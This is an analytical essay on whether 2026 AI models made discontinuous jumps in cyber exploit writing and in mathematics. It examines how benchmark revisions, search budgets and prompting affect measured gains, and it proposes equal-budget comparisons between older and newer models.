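The size of the April version's jump depends on the baseline, but there is a jump either way. The October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists Cyber ECI scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview scored eight points above GPT-5.4 and three above GPT-5.5, its closest rival.

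Scores from later models make a return to the old trend look unlikely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171, six points above Mythos. If the older security trend rose by 14 points a year, as the general index does, it would also have gained about six points in the five months between Mythos and Astra. Astra would then be about seven months ahead of the old trend, as Mythos was, which is the pattern of a level shift. If the older trend was slower, the lead has grown, and the slope may have changed as well. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

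### Finding flaws

The evidence on finding flaws looks even more dramatic at first. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

But a count of discoveries depends on how hard people look:

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. The organisations would have got the same result with their old models if they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and each dollar had been as productive as before. Spending certainly rose. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered its partners up to $100 million worth of model use, and OpenAI had its own programme.

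Earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. This evidence is weakened by the fact that recognising a flaw someone has already located may be much easier than searching a whole program for it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at the job. But even a much better tool would find little in code that people have cleaned this thoroughly, just as a much better model can gain little on a saturated benchmark.

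The closest to a direct comparison is a private Anthropic test that combines finding flaws with exploiting them. Mythos Preview caused a crash, the lowest level of success, in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That suggests Mythos Preview has a real advantage, but the test doesn't separate how much of it comes from finding the flaws.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos' main advantages here were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. With fewer false alarms, the number of flaws a security team confirms could leap even if the model is barely better at spotting them. For example, a team that can check 100 reports a week confirms 20 flaws if 20% of the reports are real, and 80 if 80% are. The model can reduce false alarms by trying to write an exploit for each suspected flaw, so progress in writing exploits makes its ability to spot flaws more useful.

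### Whether general ability explains the exploit jump

Some of the evidence points to general coding and reasoning ability. Models from two companies beat the security trend in the same month. Before Mythos, AISI's doubling time for security tasks was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software tasks. In October, Opus 5.5 and Astra, which came from different developers, both scored 169 on the general index and 171 on the Cyber ECI.

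We would also expect all of this if both companies had trained their models on security tasks. General ability explains the size of the jump less well. When AISI added Mythos to METR's software trend, the doubling time only fell from 4.2 months to 4. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, was only two weeks ahead of the general trend. If exploit writing had risen in step with general capability, it shouldn't have been seven months ahead. But METR's tasks were too short to measure Mythos well, so its software ability may have jumped by more than the figures show.

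A missing component could reconcile the two. An exploit usually fails if any part of it fails, so a modest gain in reliability over long tasks would help more here than on most benchmarks. But extra security training would produce the same scores. Anthropic could test which explanation is right by training a copy of the model without security tasks and running the same benchmarks. Outsiders can only look for models that are good at ordinary software work and come from developers who have shown little interest in security.

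### The benchmark record in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that can take a specialist several days. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The record combines Epoch AI's results with reports in The Decoder, including *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*:

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
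| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Revised | About 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

The biggest step in the table, from 31% to 75%, coincides with a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. Even a very good model usually can't score on a faulty problem. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, or 31%. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48, and it scored on none of them, it solved 15 of 29 sound ones, or 52%. Its score on the revised test could therefore have been between about 31% and 52%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors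 in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch AI's statement that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. A clean comparison would include only models that Epoch AI has tested on the revised version.

The early scores were low for other reasons too. Epoch AI multiplied the token budget by ten in November 2025 because models kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, but connection errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI generally counted those attempts as wrong.

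Even so, the rise is too large for the changes in the test to explain. In September, Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised set. The odds of success went from 1 to 19 at launch to 40 to 1, a 760-fold increase. General capability rose by roughly 17 to 20 points over the same period. In the index's formula, that would require a slope of

ln(760) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.33 to ln(760) ÷ 17 ≈ 0.39

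ARC-AGI, the steep example from earlier, has a slope of only 0.21. The slope for Tier 4 is still at least 0.3 when measured from 8% instead of 5% to allow for the faulty problems. Either the Tier 4 problems are so similar in difficulty that models learned to solve most of them at about the same time, or mathematics improved faster than general capability.

Epoch AI's field scores show a smaller difference. *AI in math* gives Astra a score of 170 in mathematics at its release and 166 in general, which puts mathematics three and a half months ahead. But field scores leave out most of any speed-up that all the leading models share.

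### From a few Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Solving an open problem is better evidence that AI can do research than solving a benchmark problem, whose answer is already known, but solutions to open problems are much harder to turn into a trend.

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or very uneven, for a long time. The evidence at the time supported him. Many attempts to solve open problems with AI focused on the thousands of questions, of every level of difficulty, left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. The first solution that the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed as an AI's own work dated from 4 January.

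The results then came quickly:

- In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.
- On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems, which an early version of Astra had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at about $2,000.
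- In September, another unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.
- On 6 October, OpenAI published solutions by the same model to 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which in turn describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Specialists certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

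None of this gives a jump in months. The number of solutions rose 37-fold, from ten in August to 372 in October, but that number is the number of problems tried multiplied by the success rate. OpenAI's success rate in October was about 9%. If it had tried 100 problems in August, its success rate then would have been 10%, and the whole increase would have come from trying more problems. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't released data on the problems its model failed to solve. Those data might show whether October's list was harder.

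A forecaster also can't compare the 9% with January's 1% to 2%, because the problems and budgets were different. The $2,000 total for the August results covers only the successful attempts, at $200 per solution. If nine in ten attempts had failed at the same cost per attempt, each solution would have cost $2,000.

The Riemann proof is a single event with no earlier score to compare it with. Earlier steps included a partial result from Claude in August and OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the final result a "very big leap forward" even from there. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond what he could follow, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

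### Could earlier models have done it?

The rush of proofs may partly reflect problems that models could already solve but nobody had given them. The best example is from the August results. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group, a structure that describes symmetry, is "sofic", which roughly means that rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Astra constructed a group that isn't. Soon afterwards, Zvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had also proved that non-sofic groups exist, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

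Alpöge then gave Fable all ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it solved five others within a day. An earlier model could therefore solve at least six of the ten. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a similar, earlier case. Two users got the first solution to one of Epoch AI's open problems from GPT-5.4 Pro, and three other models then solved it in Epoch AI's own setup.

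Attention was clearly growing. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, by Epoch AI's count. More attention can shorten a list of open problems even without much AI. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, as more people visited the website that lists them. Some of those changes only recorded old solutions that someone had rediscovered.

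Prompting also affects results. Anthropic reports that Claude's responses were sceptical of its partial result on the Riemann problem, and that it reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. According to Zvi, OpenAI's prompt for the October problems included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If a model's training text describes a problem as hopeless, the model may give up too soon, and the improvement from a new prompt can then look like a gain in ability.

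But the repeat solutions make the earlier models look more capable than they were. Anyone who gave them the problem about sofic groups after 1 August knew that it was solvable and which answer was right. The list was also biased because it contained only problems that Astra had solved. Suppose that, out of 100 open problems, Astra always solves ten and Fable solves those same ten half the time, while neither can solve the other 90. Fable would solve five of the ten published problems, and people would conclude that Astra was nothing special, even though Astra would solve twice as many of the full 100.

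In some cases, people had asked earlier models, which failed. Henry Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on one of the ten problems a month before Astra extended his work on it, and made little progress. Fable later solved the problem. OpenAI said in August that Astra had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems, and Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. Within four months, newer models had settled two of the Millennium problems. A lack of earlier attempts can't explain that, though more computing power may explain some of it, since OpenAI said it hadn't spent much on each problem in August.

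### A threshold or targeted training

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) compared five models on the same 68 open conjectures, a comparison the announcements lacked. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose conjectures that were open in August and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300, 72 hours and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of Astra settled two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

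Astra settled both conjectures and the other four models settled neither. Repeat attempts suggest that this reflects a difference in ability, at least at that price, rather than luck. With varying budgets and setups, Astra settled one conjecture in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four. If each of the other four models had had even a 50% chance on each conjecture, the chance of all eight attempts failing would have been 0.4%.

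The task might include writing Lean, so that a model has to find an argument and then formalise it. Formalising it can be laborious if the argument depends on results missing from Lean's library. If an older model finds an argument 20% of the time and can formalise 10% of the arguments it finds, it scores 2%. A newer model that is no better at finding arguments but can formalise 50% of them scores 10%.

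Astra may have succeeded where others failed because it crossed a threshold in general ability. If so, there should also have been gains in many other fields at about the same time, and those are harder to find. At its release, Astra scored 164 in software engineering, below its general score and below Fable 5.1's 167. When Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, Astra and Fable 5.1 performed about equally well. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but none could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. They struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results.

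Training on checkable answers explains that pattern better. A computer can check a Lean proof or an exploit, but not whether an experiment is worth doing. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI said the unit-distance result came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specially for mathematics. This rules out a specialised system like AlphaGo, but a general-purpose model may still have been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics.

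The two explanations can both be partly true. Targeted training may have raised reasoning ability to the level needed for long, coherent proofs, as it may have for exploits. The explanations differ in what they predict for a field without automatic checks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Litt's view of uneven progress may be more accurate than the proofs suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it, and their benchmark doesn't test the ability to discover statements.

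Some of the August success also came from recent human work. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. A model could solve such a problem because its newer training data included the relevant paper, without being any better at mathematics.

### The same tasks on the same budget

Exploit writing gives the more reliable measurement of a jump, because AISI and Epoch AI had comparable scores for many models over more than a year. Mathematics has the more impressive achievements, but its main benchmark changed partway through and scores then approached the maximum, while the open problems have no long series of scores. For both the open problems and finding software flaws, people have counted successes without recording the effort involved.

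Both fields need tests that give older and newer models the same tasks and the same budget. In this invented example, the researchers also vary the budget and count the flaws found, though solved conjectures would work equally well:

| | $10,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 40 |
| Newer model | 15 | 60 |

Someone who compared the older model on the small budget with the newer model on the large budget would report a sixfold leap. The better model accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and the larger budget accounts for the remaining factor of four.

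Much of the material for a mathematics test already exists. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so they couldn't have learned the solutions in training. Researchers could give each of those models several attempts at all 68 conjectures. They would need to include the 51 unsolved ones, because the 17 are again selected for having been solved. Models from 2025 would probably score zero, so the test would also need easier open problems to show a trend.

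*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) offers another source of problems. It tested several AI systems on the same ten questions, which mathematicians had answered in their own research but hadn't published. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten. Researchers know that each problem has a solution, and they could save some to test future models alongside today's.

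To test how well models find software flaws, researchers would give every model the same recent versions of the same programs and count confirmed flaws per dollar and per hour of staff time. The count per staff hour would show whether the main improvement is fewer false alarms. The versions would have to be recent because a newer model's training data may include descriptions of old flaws.

Researchers also have to decide whether "the same budget" means equal dollars or equal tokens. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, but OpenAI hadn't published the price when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so Astra attempts meant to cost $300 cost up to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. Equal dollars are better for predicting when people will use a model, while equal tokens are better for measuring what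 it can do with a given amount of thinking. Either way, researchers need to test more than one budget, because AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets. A test with a low limit can therefore make a large jump look small.
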